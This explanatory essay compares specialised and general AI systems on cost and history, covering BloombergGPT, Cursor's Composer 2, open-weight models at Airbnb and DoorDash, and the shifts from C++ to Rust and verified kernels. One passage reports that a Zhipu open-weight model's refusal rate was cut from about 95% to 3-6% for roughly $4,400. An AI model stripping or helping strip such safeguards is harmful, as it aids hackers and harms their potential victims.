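General AI models are improving quickly, much as universal chips did in their best years. On this reasoning, a specialised AI system currently needs either a huge advantage or a huge number of tasks. If LeCun is right that the scaling of language models will stall, the market for specialised systems should grow, including for designs unrelated to his.

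Thompson and Spanuth assume that specialised chips, like general ones, can use the latest manufacturing technology. Makers of specialised language models can benefit from progress in a similar way, by starting again from a newer general model. But a controller built on explicit equations gains much less from progress in language models, unless its builders use those models to write specifications or find proofs, as ARIA's programme intends.

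Thompson and Spanuth expect some users to be left behind because specialisation would not speed up their work much, and others because their market is too small. A third group has enough demand in total, but it is spread over many small users who cannot organise a joint purchase. Small utilities may be in that position with certified controllers. Thompson and Spanuth suggest that cloud companies could pay for the design of a specialised chip and rent out its use. A start-up or public agency could do the same for a controller.

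The companies that now scale language models were among those that benefited from specialised chips. Nvidia estimated in 2017 that its graphics processors ran a standard deep-learning task at least 35 times as fast as a general-purpose processor. Specialised hardware thus helped make general AI models affordable.

### Financial text: BloombergGPT and GPT-4

In March 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg described BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters that it had trained on a mixture of financial and general text. It was the same kind of system as the general models, but trained on different text. It was also expensive to train. The figures in *BloombergGPT* (2023) imply that it took more than half as much computation as OpenAI's GPT-3.

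OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month. Li, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, tested it on several tasks for which Bloomberg had published results and compared it with much smaller models that other researchers had trained for a single task. The scores below run from 0 to 100. Most are F1 scores, which penalise both missed and false answers, but the last row gives the percentage of correct answers.

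| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small single-task model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of financial news | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Sentiment towards a named company or topic | 75 | 88 | 87 |
| Classifying commodity headlines | 82 | 86 | 95 |
| Finding names in loan and other agreements | 61 | 57 | 83 |
| Identifying how two named entities are related | – | 47 | 56 |
| Answering a series of questions about company accounts | 43 | 76 | 61 |

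BloombergGPT had beaten older general models on most of these tasks, so the plan had worked against the competitors Bloomberg knew about. Against GPT-4, it kept a lead only in finding names. Bloomberg had a very large $F$, and its accuracy advantage became a disadvantage almost immediately.

The small models did far better for their size. Most were also language models, but the best at finding names was a conditional random field, an older statistical method that labels each word using features of the text and the labels of neighbouring words. It is the only clearly different design in the comparison, and it is easier to inspect than GPT-4 because an engineer can look up each feature's weight.

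A specialised system's error rate holds only as long as its work resembles its training data. The conditional random field scored 83 after training on agreements similar to those in the test, but only 17 after training on a standard collection of general text, though the test was small, with 98 samples. A business that buys a specialised system therefore can't safely rely on it without some way to notice when the work no longer resembles the training data.

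These results are out of date where they involve GPT-4, since current models are much stronger. They still suggest that building a large model for an entire industry is risky, because such a model costs almost as much as a general one and competes directly with general models. A small model for one stable task costs little and can be replaced when something better is available.

### Small models inside AI agents

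An AI agent handles a job in many steps, calling a language model at each one to choose an action, fill in a form or summarise a result. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, Belcak and colleagues (2025) point out that most developers send all these requests to one large general model, although many are comparatively simple. They argue that small models should take over much of the work and outline a procedure for making the switch. Belcak works at Nvidia, which sells the chips that run both large and small models and stands to gain if cheaper agents lead more businesses to use them.

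The survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) recommends using a small model by default and a large one for the hardest cases. At the insurer's prices, if a small model tries every claim and sends 20% of them on to the large one, the average cost per claim is half a cent plus a fifth of 5 cents, or 1.5 cents. This is 70% less than sending every claim to the large model.

Sending only the hard cases to the large model works only if the system can tell which cases are hard. If the small model is wrong but confident, the case never reaches the large one. No one in this debate claims that the small models are safer. They are still language models with the same opaque internals, only smaller. Their advocates would rather pay for the large model for the riskiest decisions, and the survey lists "safety-critical judgment" among the tasks that should go to it.

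VERSES claims larger savings for active inference, which is a different design from a language model, but most of the money businesses save in 2026 comes from cheaper language models.

### Businesses that adapt open-weight models

American businesses choose Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, customisable and competitive with leading American systems, according to a report published on 20 November 2026 by the chairmen of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The models also offer an alternative to relying on a few proprietary suppliers, according to a letter to the food delivery company DoorDash that the Homeland Security Committee released in July (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). DoorDash's chief technology officer, Andy Fang, said a model from the Chinese company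 Moonshot AI is "better quality" at a "cheaper cost" (Fortune, 2026).

According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. Each day, one version handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls, which adds up to about 120 million tasks a year. The chairmen want to restrict Chinese models and so have a reason to stress how widely they are used, but the details of use come from the companies themselves. At the insurer's prices, and if accuracy were the same, Airbnb would recover a $5 million investment in 11 months.

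Airbnb probably spent far less than it would cost to build such a model, because Alibaba had already paid for the pretraining. If adapting the model cost $50,000, Airbnb would break even after 1.1 million tasks, which it handles in under four days. DoorDash's answers suggest that small deployments are common. It told the committees that it had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, each costing at least $5,000 in computing and operation.

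Adapted open-weight models make it harder for alternative designs to compete on price. A start-up with a new kind of system for answering customers competes mainly with an adapted model at half a cent, rather than a frontier model at 5 cents. The adapted model also costs the customer almost nothing to set up, while the start-up still has to recover the full cost of developing its design.

Customers are fairly free to switch models. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take up to six months, but said that it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. Customers could therefore try a better alternative fairly soon, provided that it could do the same job.

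The safety record of these Chinese models is mixed. IANS reports the committees' view that user data is much less likely to go straight to China if a company runs the models on American servers. But anyone who can download a model can also remove its safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) cites the House Homeland Security Committee's figures for a recent model from the Chinese company Zhipu. For about $4,400, the share of requests that the model refused was cut from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. This matters little to Airbnb's guests but a great deal to potential victims of hacking, whom Airbnb does not consider when it weighs the cost of a model.

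### Cursor's coding model

Cursor, a popular coding tool, shows how far a company can get by specialising an open-weight model. Its maker, Anysphere, relied on models from Anthropic and OpenAI while competing with both. In March 2026 it released its own model, Composer 2. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the team started with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, a general model with about a trillion parameters, continued pretraining it mostly on code, and then used reinforcement learning to reward successful work on a large set of coding tasks. Composer 2 is therefore a large specialised model with a conventional design.

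Training raised the score on CursorBench, a test Cursor built from its own engineers' work, from 36.0 for Kimi K2.5 to 61.3 for Composer 2. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.2 and GPT-5.4 scored 63.9. Composer 2 also trailed GPT-5.4 on two public benchmarks. On one of them, OpenAI's safety filters refused five of GPT-5.4's tasks, which Cursor counted as failures, so GPT-5.4's lead there might have been slightly larger without the filters.

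VentureBeat reports that Composer 2 cost $0.50 per million tokens (words or word fragments) of input and $2.50 per million of output. The Decoder's *Cursor takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Composer 2* lists prices of $5 and $25 for Opus 4.6, and $2.50 and $15 for GPT-5.4. At those prices, a job with a million tokens of input and 100,000 of output cost $0.75 with Composer 2, $4 with GPT-5.4 and $7.50 with Opus 4.6. Customers got roughly the same quality for a tenth to a fifth of the price. Cursor's previous model, released in February, cost seven times as much as Composer 2, so the insurer's assumption that prices halve every year seems cautious.

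This success did not depend on safety. The main text of Cursor's report describes tests of accuracy, cost, code quality and instruction-following, but no tests of whether the model is harder to misuse or easier to control. Cursor was not especially transparent either. IANS reports that the public learned of Composer 2's Chinese base model only after an independent developer identified it.

Cursor, one of the most successful specialists in AI, is now part of a company that scales large models. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer SpaceXAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August, as Moon (2026) reports in *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*. Cursor (2026) said in its announcement that the deal would give it "the largest fleet of GPUs in the world" and let it build stronger models that were cheaper to run. The two companies had already released a joint model,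 which 鲍, in *SpaceX与Cursor最快本周三发布联合AI模型，剑指Opus 4.8及GPT-5.5*, describes as trained from scratch in SpaceXAI's Colossus data centre to compete with Anthropic and OpenAI.

### The cost of missed bugs

DoorDash has published unusually detailed figures for another coding job, checking changes to its software for mistakes. It tested several combinations of models on 105 past changes. In most combinations, a "scout" model marks suspicious passages and a "reviewer" model investigates them. The third column below gives the share of real problems each combination found, weighted by severity.

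| Scout and reviewer | Cost per review | Problems found |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 and Claude Fable 5 | $3.81 | 65.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 (DoorDash's production system) | $3.91 | 53.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.35 | 45.8% |
| Composer 2.5 and GPT 5.5 (medium effort) | $3.53 | 18.0% |
| GPT 5.5 alone | $0.75 | 30.7% |

The combination with Composer 2.5, the successor to Cursor's specialised model, found the fewest problems, but 92% of its weighted reports were correct, the highest share of any combination. Composer may not be the cause of the low count, since GPT 5.5 found only 19.9% of the problems when it did both jobs.

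The formula shows why DoorDash might not choose the cheapest option. The tests contained 40 critical problems. Kimi and Fable found 32 of them, while GPT 5.5 alone found 15. If a missed critical problem costs $1,000, the 17 extra finds are worth about $162 per review, far more than the $3.06 difference in price. But DoorDash deliberately chose difficult cases. If critical problems are a hundred times rarer in everyday work, the extra finds are worth $1.62 per review, which is less than the difference in price, so the cheaper option is better value when only critical problems are counted.

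A purpose-built reviewer would also be hard to justify on these figures. ZenML's summary of an earlier DoorDash account puts the volume at more than 10,000 reviews a week, at about $3 each. If a $5 million specialised system halved that cost without changing the accuracy, it would take more than six years to pay for itself at that volume. DoorDash can switch to a better combination of existing models far sooner. The best combination in its test paired a cheap open-weight model with Claude Fable 5, a frontier model at the time, so a buyer worried about costly errors had reason to keep paying a company that scales large models.

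## How have dominant approaches to AI been displaced before?

Language models became dominant only recently. Since the 1980s, researchers have dropped the leading approach to an important part of AI at least three times. Each time, they replaced it with one that was harder to inspect.

### Expert systems and Lisp machines

In the early 1980s, a company that bought artificial intelligence usually bought an expert system. It combined a database of facts with if-then rules, which programmers wrote after questioning specialists. Phillips (1999), in *If It Works, It's Not AI*, gives the example of a program for financial planners that takes a client's salary, net worth and attitude to risk and returns a list of investments. If the advice looked odd, someone could look for the rule responsible. But the rules left a lot out. Transformer describes a system for diagnosing bacterial infections that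 missed any expertise the doctors couldn't put into words.

Programmers wrote many of these systems in Lisp, a language that ordinary computers ran badly. In a comparison by Tom Knight, who helped design the first Lisp machine at MIT, a three-line program took up 576 bits on a standard research computer and 160 on a machine designed for Lisp (Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues, *Symbolics, Inc*). Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. started up in 1980 to sell such machines, at first for around $100,000 each. Much of the industry's funding came from DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. It provided most of the country's support for AI research from the 1960s to the 1990s, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999).

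Lisp machines were good, but cheaper general-purpose computers displaced them. Phillips reports that the price of a Symbolics machine fell from $140,000 to $40,000 in six years. It still cost about twice as much as a Sun Microsystems workstation that could also run Lisp, although programmers got much more done on the Symbolics. Graylin and colleagues report that Symbolics' product revenue fell from $101.6 million in fiscal 1986 to $55.6 million in fiscal 1988. Part of the drop coincided with the end of a missile-defence programme that had paid for many expert systems. Lisp Machines Inc. filed for bankruptcy in 1987 and Symbolics in 1993.

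Withington (1991) explains that the specialists' market was too small to pay for the latest chip technology, so their machines were always a few generations behind. By 1999, an ordinary computer could imitate a Symbolics machine in software about as fast as the real one had ever run. This is an awkward precedent for today's alternative designs, because Symbolics had the better product for its purpose and still lost to general-purpose machines that improved faster.

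The companies that sold expert-system software had a different problem. They hoped to sell a standard program, which costs almost nothing to copy. But somebody had to collect and enter each customer's rules, and few customers could do it themselves. So the sellers became consultants, whose revenue grows only as fast as their staff. Phillips concludes that very few of the expert systems companies built in the 1980s ever went into use. In 1986, forecasters predicted an AI market of between $2 billion and $12 billion in 1990, but actual revenue averaged about $400 million.

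The company with the battery controller could have the same problem, because each new customer may need its own world model and specification. ARIA plans to have frontier models help draft these, which would reduce the consulting work as well as the research cost.

### Speech recognition: from rules to statistics

While businesses were buying rules, speech researchers were giving them up. Their early programs relied on expert knowledge of phonemes and of how the mouth and throat form sounds. In the 1970s Frederick Jelinek of IBM and others introduced hidden Markov models, which learn typical patterns of sounds and words from data. Given a stretch of audio $A$, the program looks for the sequence of words $W$ with the highest value of

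$$P(A \mid W)\,P(W)$$

where $P(A \mid W)$ is the probability that someone saying those words would make that sound, and $P(W)$ is the probability that anyone would say them. "Recognise speech" and "wreck a nice beach" sound almost alike. If the audio fits the beach twice as well, but people say "recognise speech" a thousand times as often, the program prefers "recognise speech" by a factor of 500. Nobody has to write a rule about it.

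IBM paid for much of this work while it was unproven. Opinion changed because of a DARPA programme, begun in 1984, that regularly compared competing systems. According to *Methods and Techniques of Processing*, these evaluations clearly showed the advantage of the statistical approach, which then gradually spread in the United States and abroad. The change took about two decades from the first models.

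### Image recognition: AlexNet

Image recognition changed far more abruptly. In the annual ImageNet competition, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million labelled examples. Each program could make five guesses per photograph and was marked wrong only if all five were incorrect. The leading entrants used features researchers had designed by hand, such as counts of the edges running in each direction within a small patch. A fairly simple statistical method then learned which features went with which category.

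In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered the ImageNet image-recognition contest with AlexNet, a neural network that learned its own features from the pixels. Its error rate was 15.3%, about two-fifths lower than the runner-up's 26.2%. The 2011 winner had an error rate of 25.8%, so a year's work on hand-designed features had brought no improvement.

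AlexNet's basic design was over 20 years old. LeCun had used similar networks to read handwritten digits in the late 1980s, but most vision researchers considered neural networks a dead end for most of the next two decades. From 2004, CIFAR, a Canadian research institute, supported a small group that included Hinton, LeCun and Bengio. Training AlexNet took only two gaming graphics cards and less than a week.

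Other researchers switched within a year. Most entrants in the 2013 competition used deep neural networks, and by then Google had bought the small company that AlexNet's three creators founded.

### Translation: Google replaces its own system

Until 2016, Google Translate used a phrase-based system. It split a sentence into short phrases, looked up possible translations in an enormous table compiled from existing translations, and chose the combination that scored best. If a phrase came out wrong, an engineer could find the entry that caused it. A neural translator, which has no such table, converts the whole sentence into numbers and then produces the translation one piece at a time.

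Researchers at Google, including Sutskever, and at Bengio's laboratory in Montreal built neural translators in 2014 that performed about as well as phrase-based systems. Google and Canadian research funds therefore paid for most of the early work. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), by Yonghui Wu and colleagues, provided the decisive figures. Human raters scored translations from 0 to 6. For English to Chinese, the phrase-based system scored 4.04, the neural system 4.59 and human translators 4.99, so the neural system closed 59% of the gap between the phrase-based system and human translators. The average across several language pairs was about 60%, which Google described as a 60% reduction in errors. The test sentences were simple and stood alone, so the result is weaker evidence about long documents.

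Google began using the neural system for Chinese-to-English translation that September, and by the end of November it was handling about a third of all requests. The old approach disappeared from most of the service within a few years, but Google kept its customers, who typed into the same box as before.

### What the winners had in common

| | Early version | Deciding result | Widespread use |
|---|---|---|---|
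| Statistical speech recognition | 1970s | DARPA's evaluations, from the late 1980s | 1990s |
| Neural networks for images | Late 1980s | 2012 | 2013 |
| Neural translation | 2014 | 2016 | 2016–17 |

In speech and image recognition, most of the delay in replacing the standard method came before the deciding result. IBM, DARPA and CIFAR could fund a new method while it was still worse than the standard one because none of them depended on selling it. A start-up that needs revenue within a few years is less able to wait.

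The winners also beat the old approach at the job it was already doing. Vision researchers had accepted ImageNet's error rate as a fair test before AlexNet entered, so they could not easily dismiss the result. Safety-motivated designs are harder to prove this way because their main advantage usually lies outside the tasks that existing systems are judged on. No shared benchmark for frontier models and verified controllers gives credit for a proof, and buyers who have never asked for proofs would first have to be persuaded of their value. LeCun's planners may have an easier time in robotics. Transformer reports that a robot using V-JEPA 2, a version of the JEPA design, moved unfamiliar objects on command. Robot makers already care about that ability, so a large enough win on a shared test could help world models as ImageNet helped AlexNet.

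Existing hardware mattered too, as Hooker's hardware lottery would suggest. AlexNet ran on gaming cards, and Sun's workstations had many other uses, whereas Symbolics had to pay for its own chips from sales in a small market. Google ran its neural translator on chips it designed itself, but it had enough users to justify them.

### The Bitter Lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) would explain these results. It argues from 70 years of AI research that computing power tends to beat hand-built knowledge. Sutton's explanation is that the available computing power hardly changes during the few years of a typical research project, so the obvious way to get better results is to build in human knowledge. But computing keeps getting cheaper, and a method that can use more of it eventually catches up. For example, if expert knowledge improves results as much as a 30-fold increase in computing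 power, and the price of computing halves every two years, that advantage lasts about ten years.

One of Sutton's examples is chess. The computer that defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on searching through enormous numbers of moves. This dismayed most computer-chess researchers, who had tried to use human understanding of the game.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days, in *A Better Lesson* (2019), that human ingenuity had only moved to another part of the system. The chess computer scored positions using thousands of features that its designers had chosen with help from grandmasters. AlexNet also contained a good deal of human design. Its first layer applies the same 96 small filters across the whole picture, because an eye looks much the same anywhere in a photograph. This takes about 35,000 adjustable numbers. Without these filters, a layer of the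 same size would need a separate number for each link between an input and an output, or about 40 billion, which was too many for anyone to train in 2012.

Sutton can fairly answer that the filters encode one broad fact about pictures, whereas the older methods depended on many narrow ones. On this view, designers should build in only as much structure as they need. But that minimum depends on the available computing power and data, so researchers cannot use the lesson to predict which structure will turn out to be unnecessary.

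A run of past wins is also limited evidence about the next contest. Under Laplace's rule of succession, the chance of another success after $n$ successes in a row is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Counting chess, Go, speech, vision and translation as five wins for computation, the chance of a sixth is 86%. The formula assumes that nobody picked the cases for their outcome, but Sutton picked examples that illustrate his lesson. Bets on computing power can also come too early. Phillips mentions Thinking Machines and Kendall Square Research, which built massively parallel computers for demanding work such as AI. Both filed for bankruptcy in 1994.

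Even if Sutton is right, the lesson does not favour language models over every alternative. Silver, his former student, wants to use vast amounts of computation without any human data. Silver's earlier program AlphaZero learned chess without studying human games and beat Stockfish, a leading chess program. JEPA, like language models, learns from data, so it can use more computing power as it becomes available.

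The lesson counts mainly against hand-written rules and world models, including the symbolic parts of hybrid systems. Yuan Cao of Unreasonable Labs is deliberately defying it. The lesson applies only partly to guaranteed safe AI. An equation that engineers write for a battery is the kind of knowledge that Sutton expects learning to replace, but the search for proofs benefits directly from more computation. The safety specification records what people are willing to accept, which more computing power cannot determine.

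### Disruption from below

A newcomer that cannot beat incumbents on their own measure might still displace them. Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, called this disruptive innovation. *What Is Disruptive Innovation?* (Christensen, Raynor and McDonald, 2015) argues that incumbents keep improving their products for their most demanding customers until the products exceed what many others need. An entrant then sells something simpler or cheaper to people the incumbents neglect. The incumbents see little profit there, so they do not compete hard for these customers. The entrant's product improves until mainstream customers want it too, and by then it may be too late for the incumbents to respond.

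Photocopiers are one of their examples. Xerox sold expensive machines to large corporations, while school librarians and bowling-league operators made do with carbon paper. In the late 1970s, other companies began selling small personal copiers to those neglected users, then gradually moved into Xerox's main market.

Christensen and colleagues contrast this with a direct attack, in which the entrant offers the incumbents' best customers a better product. The incumbents then improve their own products or buy the entrant. In Christensen's original study of disk-drive makers, only 6% of the entrants that attacked directly succeeded.

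In *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015), Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested the theory on 77 cases from Christensen's first two books on the subject. They asked at least one expert on each case whether it met four conditions. Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015) lists the counts for each condition.

| Condition | Cases that met it, out of 77 |
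|---|---|
| Incumbents were steadily improving their products | 53 |
| The improvements went beyond what customers needed | 17 |
| Incumbents could have responded but failed to | 47 |
| Incumbents lost substantial ground as a result | 48 |
| All four | 7 |

If the four conditions were unrelated, four or five cases would have met them all by chance. Seven did, which is not many more, and Christensen had chosen these cases because he thought they fitted.

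In *Debating Disruptive Innovation* (Vázquez Sampere, Bienenstock and Zuckerman), Juan Pablo Vázquez Sampere objects that the theory of disruptive innovation has more than four elements and that 79 experts are too few to judge 77 industries. Adding elements could only reduce the number of cases that meet all of them, so his first objection does not help the theory. His second is stronger, because many of the verdicts must rest on one person's opinion. King and Baatartogtokh had already acknowledged that some experts might be mistaken, but argued that several random errors would not significantly change their main findings.

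They also found other explanations for the incumbents' troubles. In at least 40% of the cases, economies of scale had grown, so the market had room for fewer companies. In AI, that would help the companies that already scale large models. King (2017), in *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation*, concludes that incumbents seldom ignore new entrants. In a teaching case that Christensen co-wrote, a start-up hoped that the big camera makers would ignore its very thin camera, but an established company noticed it, launched a better one and drove the start-up from the market. Christensen, McDonald and colleagues (2018) later accepted, in *Disruptive Innovation*, that incumbents can keep their lead if they set up a separate unit that is free to pursue the new product in its own way.

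AI in 2026 partly fits Christensen's theory. Frontier models are probably better than many customers need for sorting claims or answering routine messages, and businesses have turned to cheaper open-weight models, but these are language models too. In harder work such as programming, many customers still pay more for a better model, so a simpler rival has little excess quality to exploit.

Verified controllers fit a different part of the theory, in which the entrant sells to people who previously bought nothing. If electricity companies avoid learned controllers because none comes with a guarantee, a start-up that offers one can sell to them without facing a competitor. Moving into the mainstream market is harder. A maker of small copiers could build larger and faster ones, but improving a battery controller does not turn it into a general assistant. Each step towards general work needs a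 world model of something harder to describe. The theory therefore gives much more reason to hope that verified controllers will find a profitable niche than that they will replace language models.

### Who will find the next design?

Sutskever thinks new ideas are becoming more important again. Transformer reports his view that 2012 to 2020 was an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and that AI is now going "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He worked on AlexNet and early neural translation and later co-founded OpenAI, so his view is worth taking seriously. If he is right, a small team with an unusual idea has a better chance than it had in 2023.

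The big computers are a problem for that team, though. In 2012 three people with two gaming cards could test their idea against the best systems in the world. A new general-purpose design now has to compete with models that cost vastly more to train. World models are still far behind by this standard. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, told the publication Transformer that today's general-purpose ones are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". OpenAI released GPT-2, a language model, in 2019, and its successor had over 100 times as many parameters. The ideal training data for world models, first-person video of everyday tasks, is also much scarcer than text, so start-ups pay people to wear cameras on their foreheads while they cook and do laundry.

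The incumbents are looking for new designs too. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, thinks there is a roughly 50% chance that AI still needs one or two big ideas. His company and Microsoft are both working on world models. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer to study new architectures. Shazeer helped introduce the transformer, the design behind today's language models, at Google in 2017.

An incumbent can be slow to exploit even its own invention. Google invented the transformer, but OpenAI, then a much smaller company, scaled it up and turned it into ChatGPT. Google had to rush to catch up, but it had the money and engineers to do so, and it is still one of the leading developers. OpenAI's success is probably the best precedent for a newcomer today, although OpenAI's own approach was to scale the transformer.

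Language models might also find their own successor. Adam Marblestone told Transformer that a scaled-up model could invent a way round its own limits by doing the research itself, though he doubts this will happen soon. Others expect automated AI researchers within a year or two. If they are right, the incumbents will probably find the next design first, because they have the strongest models and the most computing power to run them.

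## Has a safer technology ever displaced an entrenched one?

The methods that took over speech recognition, vision and translation were adopted because they worked better, not for safety. Other industries offer closer parallels to the alternative designs. Programmers are gradually moving from C and C++, the standard languages for system software, to Rust, a safer language. Formally verified software offers stronger guarantees than Rust but has stayed in a few small markets. Some scholars believe that safer nuclear reactors lost to a design with a head start.

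### How a memory error happens

C and C++ let programmers manage the computer's memory directly, which makes programs fast but allows a dangerous kind of mistake. Suppose the battery controller is a C++ program that keeps a list of meter readings. One part of the program saves the memory address of the first reading. When another part adds a reading and the list outgrows its space, the program copies the list to a larger space and releases the old one. The program may then reuse the old space for other data, such as a network message. If it later looks up the first reading at the old address, it gets part of that message instead, so the sender can choose the reading the controller uses. If the program writes to an outdated address, an attacker can sometimes take it over completely.

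The C++ compiler, which translates the program into machine instructions, accepts this code. Tests can easily miss the problem, because on most runs the old space still holds the old reading.

The same mistake looks like this in Rust:

```rust
let mut readings = vec![40, 39, 38];
let first = &readings[0];   // notes where the first reading is
readings.push(37);          // may move the whole list
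println!("{}", first);      // uses the old address
```

The Rust compiler rejects this program with an error. It works out how long the program uses each reference to a piece of data and allows no other part of the program to change the data during that time. The last line still uses `first`, so the line before it cannot change the list. If the programmer swaps those two lines, the program compiles. The rule also rejects some harmless programs, which programmers have to rewrite. The compiler cannot always determine in advance whether a program will read past the end of a list, so Rust checks for this while the program runs and stops the program before it happens.

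In Dalrymple and colleagues' terms, the compiler is a verifier for one narrow specification. It proves nothing about whether the controller makes good decisions.

### Why C and C++ lasted so long

In its documentation, the Android Open Source Project attributes more than 60% of high-severity vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit) and millions of crashes to memory errors. It also reports that over 70% of Android's platform code is written in C, C++ and similar languages. Rewriting all that code would be enormously expensive and would introduce new mistakes.

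Safer languages such as Java have existed since the 1990s, but most of them rely on a background process to free unused memory. This process takes time and can interrupt the program at bad times, which is acceptable in a shopping app but not in the core of an operating system. Rust does most of its checking before the program runs, so the finished program loses little speed. It was the first widely used language to offer this safety without Java's delays.

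### Android's results

Google began shifting new Android development to memory-safe languages, including Rust, around 2019. Google (2024) and Vander Stoep's *Rust in Android* (2025) report the results. ThreatDown, a security company's blog, gives the counts for 2019 and 2022.

| Year | Memory errors as a share of Android vulnerabilities | Number of memory vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 76% | 223 |
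| 2022 | 35% | 85 |
| 2024 | 24% | 36 (projected from 27 by September) |
| 2025 | Below 20% | – |

These figures imply that the total number of vulnerabilities fell by about half, from about 293 in 2019 to about 150 in 2024, even though other vulnerabilities increased from about 70 to about 114. That increase therefore explains only part of the falling share. Rust was not the only cause of the improvement, since some of the new code was in Java or Kotlin and Google was also making its old code safer.

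Google achieved this without rewriting most of its old code. People find and fix flaws over time, so old code contains fewer of them per line than new code. If flaws last $\lambda$ years on average, the fraction left after $t$ years is

$$e^{-t/\lambda}$$

In its simulation, Google assumes that a flaw lasts 2.5 years on average. At that rate, 1,000 flaws would fall to about 135 in five years if programmers added no new ones. Most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages in 2024, but that code was getting safer as it aged. A company can therefore get most of the benefit by using safer languages only for new code.

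Programmers can also put Rust where the danger is greatest. A phone's modem, for example, runs tens of megabytes of mostly C and C++ code, according to TechSpot. Google's *Bringing Rust to the Pixel Baseband* describes how engineers left that code in place and added one Rust component to the Pixel 10's modem to interpret replies from the internet's address directory. Attackers can send malicious data to that part of the modem.

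Rust also seems to have made development faster. Vander Stoep, who works at Google, compared Rust and C++ changes of similar size. The Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions and spent about 25% less time in review. Among medium and large changes, engineers had to withdraw Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes. Google did not assign projects to languages at random, so the Rust projects may have been easier. But many engineers worked in both languages, which makes it less likely that Rust attracted better programmers. The advantage in review time grew sharply between 2023 and 2024, which Vander Stoep attributes to the team's growing experience. A company that judged Rust after a short trial would have missed much of this benefit.

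By late 2025 Google had found one potential memory vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Android's Rust code, and had fixed it before release. The historical rate for C and C++ was about 1,000 per million lines. The comparison overstates Rust's advantage, because people have had much longer to search the older code. But even if the Rust code contains nine more flaws, its rate would be 500 times lower. The flaw was in code that programmers had marked as "unsafe", which lets them do things the compiler can't check. About 4% of the Rust code is marked this way. Another of Android's defences would have stopped attackers from exploiting the flaw.

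### Who wanted the change, and who gained

Governments supported the move to safer languages, but mostly after it had started. In December 2023 the cybersecurity agencies of the United States and four allies urged software makers to publish plans for eliminating memory errors. Google (2025) mentions the approval of two American agencies, the NSA and CISA, when it explains why it used Rust for sharing files with Apple devices. But the agencies' advice was not binding, and Google had decided to move to safer languages years before. Google says it acted because memory errors were becoming more expensive and complicated to manage. Preventing them cost less than constant patches, defences that slowed its products down and automated searches that still missed flaws.

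Rust has not fully displaced C++ even at Google. The amount of C++ in Android is still growing, because Android's own developers added roughly as much C++ as Rust in 2024 and slightly less in the first three quarters of 2025.

Rust did not make its original sponsor rich either. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, supported the language from its early years but released it for free. In 2020 Mozilla cut about 250 jobs, including those of many Rust contributors, and the following year a foundation backed by Google, Microsoft and Amazon took over. Rust changed practice across the industry, but through companies that already dominated software.

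### Software with a proof

Rust prevents one type of mistake, but the developers of seL4 tried to prevent every departure from a program's specification. seL4 is a microkernel, the small central part of an operating system that keeps other programs apart and controls which data each can reach. Its developers wrote a mathematical description of how the kernel should behave, then produced a computer-checked proof that its code, about 10,000 lines of C, always behaves that way. They later proved that, in a suitably configured system, no program can read or change another's data without permission.

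Klein and colleagues (2014), who developed the seL4 kernel, estimate that designing and writing it took 2.2 person-years and proving it correct took 20.5, for a total cost of $362 per line of code. Nearly half of the proof effort went into general tools that later projects could reuse, so they expected a similar kernel to cost $127 per line, about twice as much as conventional development with no assurance. They cite an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for a high level of security certification that demands less than their proof. The proof was therefore good value for a buyer who already needed certified software, but not for one who was content with ordinary testing.

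Early use of the kernel had revealed 16 defects in its C code. While proving the code correct, the developers found another 144 that testing had missed. Many were simple typing errors, but some could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in.

How much slower the verified kernel was depended on the task. Sending a short message between programs took 227 processor cycles in the verified kernel, 206 in a comparable unverified one and 188 in the fastest unverified version of seL4. But the verified kernel's guaranteed response time to an urgent signal was about half a millisecond, which Klein and colleagues thought was roughly ten times longer than necessary. They knew how to reduce the delay, but doing so would have made the proof much harder.

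The proof also makes the kernel harder to change. Small improvements that took a day to write took two or three more days to verify, and redesigning how the kernel schedules its work required nine person-months of proof. This is a serious disadvantage for a company whose product changes every week.

Even a perfect program can fail if the compiler translates it incorrectly. CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues developed in France, comes with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the original program does. In 2011 researchers at the University of Utah fed millions of random programs to various compilers and reported over 325 bugs. By the end, CompCert was the only one in which they could not find a mistranslation. CompCert is now a commercial product, but most programmers still use free compilers that produce faster code and have been reliable enough for them.

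### The helicopter that hackers could not take over

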